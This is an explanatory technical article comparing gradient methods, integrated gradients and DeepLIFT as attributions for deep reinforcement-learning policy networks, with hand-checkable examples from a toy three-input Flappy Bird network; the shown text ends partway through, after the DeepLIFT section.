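# Comparing DeepLIFT, Shapley-value sampling, feature ablation and gradient methods as explanations of deep reinforcement-learning policies

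## How a policy network chooses an action, and what an attribution says about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of speeds and distances, and takes an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on an observation. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, called a policy network, that maps an observation to an action or to scores over the possible actions.

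An engineer can learn almost nothing from a policy network's weights about why it chose a given action. Feature attribution tries to explain the choice by scoring each part of the observation for its influence on the action. Four families of attribution method are in common use: gradient methods, DeepLIFT, feature ablation and Shapley-value sampling. People mostly use them to explain classifiers, and *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that attribution faces new challenges in deep reinforcement learning. No published study seems to run all four families on the same policies, so comparing them means combining studies that each cover only some of them.

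### Rewards, returns and observations

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the total reward it collects in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards often count for less. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write the return from step t as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

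where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A common setting is γ = 0.99, at which a reward 50 steps further off counts for about 60% as much. The reason an action is good may therefore lie many steps ahead, while the network computes the action from what it observes now (plus, in some designs, a memory of earlier steps). An attribution on the network's output concerns only that computation.

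*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the state, which is the full situation, from the observation, which may give only partial information about it. For example, a still image of a moving ball does not show the ball's direction. Designers of game-playing agents address this by stacking recent frames, usually four, as *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains. A stack of four 84-by-84-pixel frames holds 28,224 numbers.

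A feature is one component of the observation, or a group of components that the analyst treats as one. A network that reads three distances and a speed naturally has four features. For the stacked frames, 28,224 separate scores would be too many to be useful, so an analyst might group the pixels that make up the ball. The analyst must still choose whether to group them within each frame or across all four, because the ball's position in the latest frame is different information from its movement across the frames.

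### What comes out of the network

Policy networks differ in their last layer, and the last layer settles which numbers are available to explain.

In one common design, the network outputs a Q-value for each action, its estimate of the total future reward after taking that action in the current state. The original deep Q-network (DQN), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), has one linear output unit for each valid action, so a single pass yields every Q-value. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

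Other networks learn the policy directly. For a fixed set of actions, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a last layer with one neuron per action, whose raw scores represent preferences. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities: action i, with logit z_i, gets e^{z_i} divided by the sum of e^{z_j} over all actions j. The agent can draw an action at random from these probabilities or take the most likely one. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a logit has meaning only relative to the others. A Q-value has meaning on its own because it is an estimate in units of reward.

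Some tasks need several choices at once, such as a direction and a button. A network can then have several discrete heads, each with its own softmax. OpenAI Five, an agent that played the video game Dota 2, had an action space with four such components, of 30, 4, 189 and 81 options. These allow 1,837,080 combinations, but heads of those sizes would need only 304 logits in total. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, treats the components as independent and multiplies their probabilities. Both OpenAI Five and the StarCraft agent AlphaStar masked illegal actions by replacing their logits with negative infinity before the softmax, so masked actions have no finite logit to attribute.

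Robots and industrial plants usually take continuous commands, such as a torque or a valve setting. The network typically outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each command, and the agent samples from that distribution. In the PPO implementation that the ICLR Blog Track guide reproduces, the spread of the distribution is learned but does not depend on the observation, so features can influence only the means. The program also clips each sampled command to the range the environment allows. If a mean is far beyond the limit, a feature can shift it considerably without changing what the machine does, but an attribution on the raw mean would still include the shift. *RN-D* (2026) studies an alternative that divides the range of each command into bins and applies a separate softmax to each command's bins, so the policy has several discrete heads.

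### A bird with three inputs

The mobile game Flappy Bird illustrates these definitions. The player makes a bird flap its wings to pass through gaps between pipes, scoring one point per pipe. The game is popular in reinforcement-learning research, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Capsules in Advanced Game Environments* (2018) notes that agents can play it either from images or from a short list of numbers, such as the bird's position, its velocity and the distance to the next pipe.

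Take a stripped-down version with three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- d, the bird's distance below the gap
- v, its falling speed
- s, the score so far

The network has two actions and two logits:

- flap logit = max(0, 2d + v − 2) + s
- wait logit = 0.5 + s

This network is an untrained example made for this text. Its weights are round numbers so that readers can check every method by hand. The bird takes the action with the larger logit.

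| Observation (d, v, s) | Flap logit | Wait logit | Softmax probability of flapping | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.62 | flap |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | wait |

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks. Here it stays at zero until 2d + v exceeds 2. The flap logit is larger than the wait logit only when 2d + v exceeds 2.5, so the bird flaps when it is both well below the gap and falling. At d = 1 the speed must exceed 0.5, and at v = 1 the distance must exceed 0.75. The score adds the same amount to both logits, so it never affects the choice.

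### Attribution, target output and baseline

An attribution assigns each feature a number for its influence on one chosen output at one input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it formally for a network F, an input x with n features and a reference input x′. The attribution is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x), relative to x′.

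F has to return a single number, called the target output, but most policy networks return several. The target might be a logit, a probability, a difference of logits, a Q-value or a motor command. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the target in classification is usually the output for the correct class. A policy has no label that marks one action as correct, so whoever wants the explanation has to choose the target.

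The choice of which output to explain also determines what the sign of an attribution means. *ReShap* (2026) describes a policy with two actions coded −1 and 1, where a positive attribution means that the feature pushes the policy towards action 1 and a negative one means that it pushes the policy towards action −1. If each action has its own logit, a positive attribution on the flap logit means only that the feature raised that logit, and it may have raised the other one too.

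Different targets can correspond to different kinds of question about an agent. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), its predictions (the results it expects) and its outcomes (the results it gets, such as the reward it collects). Logits and motor commands fall under behaviour, and Q-values under predictions. Outcomes are not outputs of the network, because they depend on how the environment responds.

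The reference input x′, called the baseline, is an observation that represents the absence of a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing out that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. They recommend a baseline for which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual options, which include all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, and purpose-made inputs such as a blurred copy of the image.

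A neutral baseline is harder to find for a policy than for an object recogniser, which can give every label a low score. An agent has to do something at every step, and the bird at (0, 0, 0) waits, so attributions measured from that baseline explain the change from one decision to another. The meaning of zero also depends on how the program prepares its inputs. For the bird, zero describes a real moment in the game, when it is level with the gap, is not falling and has no points yet. Atari agents usually receive pixel values divided by 255, so zero is black. Many robot-control programs subtract a running mean from each observation, so an all-zero baseline is the average observation from training, which may be an ordinary moment of walking.

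An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Let the output be x₁ times x₂, and the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the two features play identical roles, and two standard methods give each of them ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature has not changed, so the second gets all the credit. Neither attribution is wrong, though the model and the prediction are the same in both cases, so a score is close to useless if it is reported without its baseline.

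Many methods are designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the target output at the input minus the target output at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues note that this property is also called summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT literature and efficiency in game theory. For the bird, complete attributions add up to 2 − 0 = 2 on the flap logit and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on the wait logit. Checking the sum is useful for catching calculation errors, but it is a weak test of whether the individual scores are right. For example, scores of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) for d, v and s both add up to the required 2 on the flap logit, but the first set gives distance 1 and speed 0, and the second does the reverse.

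### One decision or an average over many

Everything so far concerns one decision. In explainable reinforcement learning this is a local explanation, while a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words differently, for the effect of tiny changes around an input and the effect of a feature relative to a baseline.)

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) explains a controller for industrial compressed air at both levels, using attributions based on Shapley values. Averages over many inputs show which features matter consistently, such as the pressure. Scatter plots of each feature's attribution against its value show whether the relation is, for instance, linear or saturating. Charts for single decisions show how each input value contributed to the output.

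Averaging a feature's signed scores over many observations can hide its influence. If the feature pushes towards braking in half the observations and towards accelerating in the other half, the scores may cancel out. Averaging absolute values avoids this but loses the direction. Frequent decisions also dominate an average. If a bird flaps in one frame out of twenty, an average over the whole game mostly describes the decisions to wait.

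### The four families in brief

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an open-source library for the PyTorch framework, covers all four families.

- Gradient methods measure how steeply the target output rises or falls as each feature changes, and some of them combine that slope with the feature's value or its distance from the baseline.
- DeepLIFT compares the activity of the network's units at the input with their activity at the baseline, and passes the difference in output back through the layers to the features.
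- Feature ablation replaces a feature, or a group of features, with its baseline value and records how much the target output changes.
- Shapley-value sampling starts from the baseline, switches features to their actual values one at a time in random orders, and averages the change that each feature brings.

### What people want the explanations for

Attributions can help debug an agent that does something odd by narrowing down which input to look at. The process-control study recommends single-decision charts for this purpose and for validating edge cases. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate a model's errors from those of the method that explains it. If a controller seems to ignore a pressure sensor, for example, the controller may actually ignore it, or the method may have missed its influence.

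Attributions can also help find spurious cues, features that accompanied the right action during training but have no bearing on the task. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) mentions that Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT on a medical classifier, rather than a policy, to make sure that it relied on clinically important features when it predicted whether patients could come off mechanical ventilation. In a game, the score display would be an obvious candidate for a spurious cue. The bird's network does read the score, s, but s never changes what the bird does, so a large attribution to s on the flap logit would wrongly suggest that the bird's actions depend on a spurious cue.

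Attributions can also be used for assurance before deployment. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) give trust, compliance and debugging as the reasons interpretability matters in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, autonomous driving and finance. Beechey and colleagues ask whether a human operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. Assurance is the most demanding use of an attribution method. Someone debugging a policy can treat a score as a hint and test it by other means, but an operator who relies on attributions to approve a controller needs them to be right about what the network does, even in rare situations that barely affect an average.

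## Gradient methods: saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient attribution uses backpropagation to compute how the target output would change if each input feature changed slightly. Training a neural network uses the same procedure to compute how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, but attribution holds the weights fixed. Gradient methods differ in the inputs at which they compute these gradients and in what they do with them afterwards.

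### The plain gradient

For a target output F, the gradient at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which F changes when feature i changes and the other features stay the same. At (1, 1, 1) the bird's ReLU is active, because 2d + v − 2 equals 1, so the flap logit near that point is 2d + v − 2 + s and its gradient is (2, 1, 1). Moving the bird 0.01 closer to the gap would lower the logit by 0.02.

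The gradient measures local sensitivity, which can differ a lot from how much a feature contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

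The size of a gradient also depends on the feature's units. Suppose a drone's policy reads altitude in metres and tilt in radians, and the gradients of one logit are 0.5 per metre and 2 per radian. Tilt looks four times as influential as altitude. If the engineers record tilt in degrees instead, its gradient falls to about 0.035 per degree, and altitude looks 14 times as influential as tilt, although the drone flies as before. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation removes this dependence on units. Programs that standardise observations do this implicitly, as long as the analyst takes gradients with respect to the standardised values.

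Saliency maps, which display scores as a heatmap over an image, often show only the absolute value |∂F/∂xᵢ|. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that this gave clearer maps for photographs, possibly because the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background a positive one. Dropping the sign is a bigger loss for a policy that reads physical quantities, because an absolute value can't show an engineer whether a higher speed makes braking more or less likely.

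### Early maps of game-playing agents

Researchers began applying gradient maps to game-playing agents soon after the first deep Q-networks appeared. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced a Q-network with two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage of each action over the others, and showed a saliency map for each stream. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) mapped the absolute gradients of an agent's value and policy outputs in a shooting game and found that both maps centred on the monster.

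In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) described gradient saliency maps as the main tool then used to visualise deep reinforcement-learning agents. They thought the maps were generally poor because the pixel change that raises an output fastest need not look like anything the game could display. They instead blurred patches of the image, a form of feature ablation.

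Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the question more broadly, with four kinds of agent, two Atari games (Breakout and Seaquest) and six visualisation methods. They found plain gradients very noisy throughout and considered them poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network, produced the most stable maps. One Seaquest agent scored over 3,000 points, about as many as a comparable network, although its code contained two errors. Its guided-backpropagation maps showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, and the researchers traced both errors to that stream.

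The maps were less useful for explaining actions. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap for a chosen output, to highlight the fish that the agent was chasing or avoiding, but it did not.

There is also reason to be wary of guided backpropagation, whose maps looked best. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give a zero score to a feature that changed the output. Other researchers had reported that its maps of image classifiers partly reconstruct the picture, much as an edge detector would, whatever the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for game-playing agents, but they rely on visual inspection, and an edge detector would also produce a clean outline of a fish. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) counted 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 papers, that cited saliency maps of various kinds as evidence.

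### Noise and SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suggest that gradient maps look noisy because the gradient itself fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They added noise to a photograph that was too faint for a person to see, and followed one pixel's partial derivatives along the way from the original to the noisy copy. The derivatives changed considerably, though the network classified every image on the way correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

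SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

where each εₖ is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Judging by eye, they recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the input's range, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples.

The bird's network has one such jump, where its ReLU switches on. At (0.76, 0.5, 1) the gradient of the flap logit is (2, 1, 1), and at (0.74, 0.5, 1) it is (0, 0, 1). With σ = 0.15, SmoothGrad gives roughly (1, 0.5, 1) at both points. This average describes the neighbourhood better than either gradient does, but it hides the location of the threshold, which someone debugging a controller may want to know.

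The noisy copies can also fall outside the valid range of the input, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples. For the bird at (1, 1, 1), every feature is at its maximum, so about seven in eight noisy copies have at least one feature above what the game allows.

### Gradient times input

SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity. A simple way to estimate each feature's contribution is to multiply its value by its partial derivative, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. In a linear model such as the investment example, this gives exactly what each feature adds to the output. The feature's units also cancel, so the result is the same whether the drone's tilt is in radians or degrees.

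For the bird's flap logit at (1, 1, 1), the scores are again (2, 1, 1), because every feature equals 1. They add up to 4, but the logit is only 2 higher than at (0, 0, 0). The method extends the slope at the input back to (0, 0, 0), as if the ReLU were active throughout. The logit there would then be −2, but it is actually 0.

The error comes from the bias of −2 inside the ReLU. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a proof that gradient times input agrees with integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline whenever scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. A ReLU network without biases has this property. Without the −2, the flap logit at (1, 1, 1) would be 4 and would equal the sum of the scores. Policy networks normally have biases, so an analyst should not expect the sum to match the logit.

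Gradient times input also has a hidden baseline of zero, so any feature that equals zero gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. Likewise, a bird level with the gap has d = 0, so distance scores zero even if being level is the reason the bird waits. Moving the zero point also changes the scores. If a program subtracts an average speed of 0.5 from v before passing it to an otherwise equivalent network, the speed's score at (1, 1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.5.

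Sensitivity and contribution can differ greatly in trained networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The signed scores from plain gradients had almost no correlation (between −0.08 and 0.02) with those from gradient times input and closely related methods. This was a forecasting network rather than a policy, but its input was a short list of continuous quantities, as it is for many robot controllers.

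### Flat regions

Gradient times input shares another weakness with the plain gradient. Both give a feature zero attribution if small changes to it leave the output unchanged. A ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative. At (0.5, 0.5, 1), for example, 2d + v − 2 is −0.5, and the gradient of the flap logit is (0, 0, 1). Distance and speed decide everything this bird does, but they are still too low to activate the ReLU, so someone reading the gradient would conclude that the bird pays attention only to the score.

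The same problem occurs at the other end of a unit's range, where the unit has reached its limit, or saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output. Gradients therefore lack the property they call sensitivity, which requires that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.

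Saturation is common in control, where many networks pass a motor command through the tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. If a feature pushes the input of tanh from 0 to 3, the command rises from zero to 99.5% of full power, but the slope there is only about 0.01. The gradient would therefore be smallest when the machine is acting most forcefully. A softmax probability close to 1 flattens in a similar way. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by comparing with the baseline, and integrated gradients avoids it by including slopes from points where the function is not flat.

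### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies the average by how far each feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate along the line gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′), so the scores satisfy completeness.

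For the bird, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) consists of the points (α, α, α). The ReLU's input is 3α − 2, which is positive only when α > 2/3. The slope for distance is therefore 0 for the first two-thirds of the line and 2 for the last third, an average of 2/3. The average is 1/3 for speed and 1 for the score. The attributions (2/3, 1/3, 1) add up to 2, as they should. The irrelevant score s still gets the largest attribution because the target output is unhelpful, which a better method can't correct.

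In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

| Steps (m) | Distance | Speed | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 1 | 2.02 |
| Exact | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The formula is gradient times input when there is one step and the baseline is all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. Large errors are most likely when the output changes within a short stretch of the line. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes this as a common problem with image classifiers,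 whose output may rise quickly near the baseline and then level off, so most later steps add little but noise.

The straight-line path is also a choice. If the bird first moves from d = 0 to d = 1 and then speeds up, the ReLU switches on as it speeds up, and the attributions are (0, 1, 1), which also add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles and have equal values.

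### Choosing a baseline for a policy

Integrated gradients uses only the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input, so its result depends on the baseline. For the bird at (0.5, 0.5, 1), a baseline of (0, 0, 0) doesn't help because the ReLU stays off along the whole line, and the result is (0, 0, 1), the same as the plain gradient. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), where the bird flaps, the result is (−2/3, −1/3, 0). Compared with that baseline, being closer to the gap and falling more slowly lowered the flap logit by 1. The second baseline is therefore the better choice for explaining why the bird did *not* flap.

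All-zero and average observations are the usual baselines, but either may be a state the agent can never reach. Higgs and colleagues note that the all-zero state of the Lorenz system is an unstable equilibrium away from the states the system visits. An attribution from that baseline therefore explains how the output differs from its value at a state that never occurs. An average state may also be impossible. For example, a walking robot's average pose has its legs side by side, although one leg is ahead of the other for most of each stride. A policy network has not been trained on such observations, so its outputs and gradients there are more or less arbitrary, and integrated gradients includes them in its scores.

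Even between two real observations, the points along a straight line may be unrealistic. If the ball is in different places in two Atari frames, the frame halfway between them shows two half-bright balls. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, raise the same objection for bank forecasts, where a point halfway between two versions of a model may be meaningless. They add that a system that sorts a continuous quantity into buckets has a slope of zero almost everywhere. A policy that reads a speed as "low", "medium" or "high" would have both problems.

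Experiments on agents do not settle which default baseline is better. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied integrated gradients to agents that control simulated robot arms from camera images, and reported better results with the average image as the baseline than with a black one. But an average of many camera images is not a scene the arm could encounter, and the study compared its saliency methods largely by how interpretable the maps looked.

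Mei and Lin explain why a forecast changed by using the inputs of the earlier run as the baseline. An analyst can also do this for a policy, using an earlier observation from the same episode, which is certain to be a state that the agent can reach. Suppose the bird waited at (0.5, 1, 1) a moment ago and is now at (1, 1, 1). With the earlier observation as the baseline, the attributions on the flap logit are (1, 0, 0), meaning that the bird flaps now because it has dropped further below the gap. Speed gets zero attribution because it has not changed, even though the bird would not flap at this distance if it were falling slowly.

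Martino and Tschiatschek replace the input baseline with a reference prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method gradually changes the input so that the network's prediction approaches this reference. They tested it on image classifiers, but the idea is attractive for policies, since an agent with no preference among its actions is close to what "neutral" should mean. However, a neutral output alone is not enough, because the result depends on which neutral point the method approaches. The bird's two logits are equal at both (1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 1, 1). Speed gets all the credit for the flap at (1, 1, 1) with the first point as the baseline, and distance gets all the credit with the second.

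### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is clearly right, an analyst can average over several. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced this as expected gradients, the basis of the method now known as GradientSHAP. Each draw picks a random baseline b from a dataset and a random point on the line from b to x, and multiplies the gradient there by x − b. As Mei and Lin write it, the attribution is the average over many draws:

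GSᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ]

The scores then add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baselines. If the bird's baselines are (0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 1), each picked half the time, the scores for the flap logit at (1, 1, 1) are (5/6, 1/6, 1/2). They add up to 1.5, which is 2 minus the average of 0 and 1.

For a policy, the natural dataset is a recording of the agent's own observations. Every baseline is then a state the agent has met, though the points between the baseline and the input may still be unrealistic. The result also depends on what the recording contains. The bird mostly waits, so GradientSHAP mostly compares the current decision with waiting. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises expected gradients for treating all baselines as equally suitable for every input, and weights them instead.

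### Cost

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every feature, whether there are three or 28,224. Gradient times input takes practically the same amount of computation. SmoothGrad multiplies that amount by the number of samples, integrated gradients by the number of steps, and GradientSHAP by the number of draws. Explaining every frame of a 2,000-frame episode takes 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes with the plain gradient, and 100,000 of each with 50-step integrated gradients, although a program can process the steps in batches. Each additional target output needs its own backward passes, and using a second baseline for integrated gradients requires repeating the whole calculation.

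## DeepLIFT: comparing activations with a reference

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by computing gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) uses only the input and the baseline, which is called the "reference". It runs the network on both, records how much each neuron's activation differs, and uses those differences to divide the change in the target output among the features. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) tests the method on classifiers of handwritten digits and DNA sequences.

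### From differences to multipliers

Suppose a neuron has activation x at the input and x⁰ at the baseline. Its difference is Δx = x − x⁰. If this neuron feeds another neuron y, DeepLIFT assigns it a contribution C(x→y), which is its share of Δy. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x→y) = C(x→y) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a partial derivative, but it covers the whole distance from the baseline instead of an infinitesimal step. Multipliers also combine in the same way as derivatives, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, showed. If the features xᵢ feed hidden neurons yⱼ, which feed the target output z, then

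m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z)

A program can therefore compute the multipliers by working backwards from the target output one layer at a time, as it would for a gradient. It then multiplies each feature's multiplier by Δxᵢ to get that feature's attribution.

Completeness holds because DeepLIFT requires the contributions to each neuron to add up to that neuron's difference. Adding up the attributions gives

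Σᵢ Δxᵢ × m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→z) × Σᵢ C(xᵢ→yⱼ) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→z) × Δyⱼ = Δz

and the same argument works for any number of layers.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

We still need to decide how much each input contributes to a single neuron. For a weighted sum, y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the Linear rule gives input i the contribution wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels out.

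A function with one input, such as a ReLU or tanh, needs no division of credit, because the single input must account for the whole difference. The Rescale rule sets

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx = (f(x) − f(x⁰)) / (x − x⁰)

If x is very close to x⁰, the program uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

For the bird's flap logit at (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the two runs give these values:

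| Quantity | Baseline | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU input, 2d + v − 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score, s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flap logit | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ReLU's multiplier is 1/3. Distance reaches the ReLU with a weight of 2, so its attribution is 1 × 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Speed gets 1/3 and the score gets 1. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions, but DeepLIFT needed only one backward pass. The two methods agree because the ReLU's input rises steadily along the line from the baseline to the input, so the ReLU's average slope on that line is also 1/3. The methods also agree on any network with a single layer of ReLUs or similar functions.

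DeepLIFT also avoids jumps at thresholds. When the bird moves from (0.74, 0.5, 1) to (0.76, 0.5, 1), the ReLU switches on, and the gradient-times-input score for distance jumps from 0 to 1.52. The DeepLIFT score rises only from 0 to about 0.015, which is consistent with the small change in the logit.

DeepLIFT still needs a good baseline. It assigns zero attribution to distance and speed at (0.5, 0.5, 1) when the baseline is (0, 0, 0), as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against, and in some cases averaging over several baselines.

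### When contributions cancel

The Rescale rule can mislead when some inputs push a neuron up and others push it down. Suppose a delivery robot's speed command is the smaller of two limits, a for the bend ahead and b for a nearby pedestrian. A network can compute this as a − ReLU(a − b). With a = 3, b = 1 and a zero baseline, the Rescale rule assigns 0 to the bend limit and 1 to the pedestrian limit, even though both limits must be above zero for the robot to move.

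Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input difference, Δx⁺ and Δx⁻, and measures the effect of each part both before and after adding the other:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The two parts then have separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. For the robot's ReLU, Δx⁺ is 3 and Δx⁻ is −1, so Δy⁺ = 2.5 and Δy⁻ = −0.5. The bend's attribution is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the pedestrian's is also 0.5. Someone who wants to know which limit is holding the robot back right now would prefer the Rescale scores to these.

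Shrikumar and colleagues used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to erase in order to turn one handwritten digit into another. RevealCancel shifted the network's output towards the new digit more than the Rescale rule or the gradient-based methods did. On DNA sequences, however, RevealCancel passed on noise from neurons that had not fired, and the best combination used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the final layer.

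People who explain policies with DeepLIFT often cannot choose which of its rules to use. The PyTorch implementation in Captum supports only the Rescale rule, as Chrysopoulos (2023) notes in *Explaining AuctionGym Policies with Gradient Based Attribution Algorithms*, a master's thesis on bidding agents.

### The same function written in two ways

With two or more layers of nonlinearities, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can disagree. Consider these two small networks:

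- A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU, and they give the same output for every input. The output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the zero baseline.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the ReLU on x₁ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) scores | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
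| Integrated-gradients scores | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In network B, the outer ReLU's input is 0 at the baseline and 1 at (3, 1), so the Rescale rule treats the ReLU as if it were active along the whole path. On the straight line between the two points, that input first drops below 0 and becomes positive only halfway along. DeepLIFT misses this dip because it does not evaluate the network between the two points. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks here, but such agreement is not guaranteed in general.

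DeepLIFT lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires networks with identical outputs for every input to get identical attributions. This is awkward for anyone who audits a policy, because the DeepLIFT scores may change if an engineer rearranges a controller's layers before installing it on a robot, even if the robot behaves the same way.

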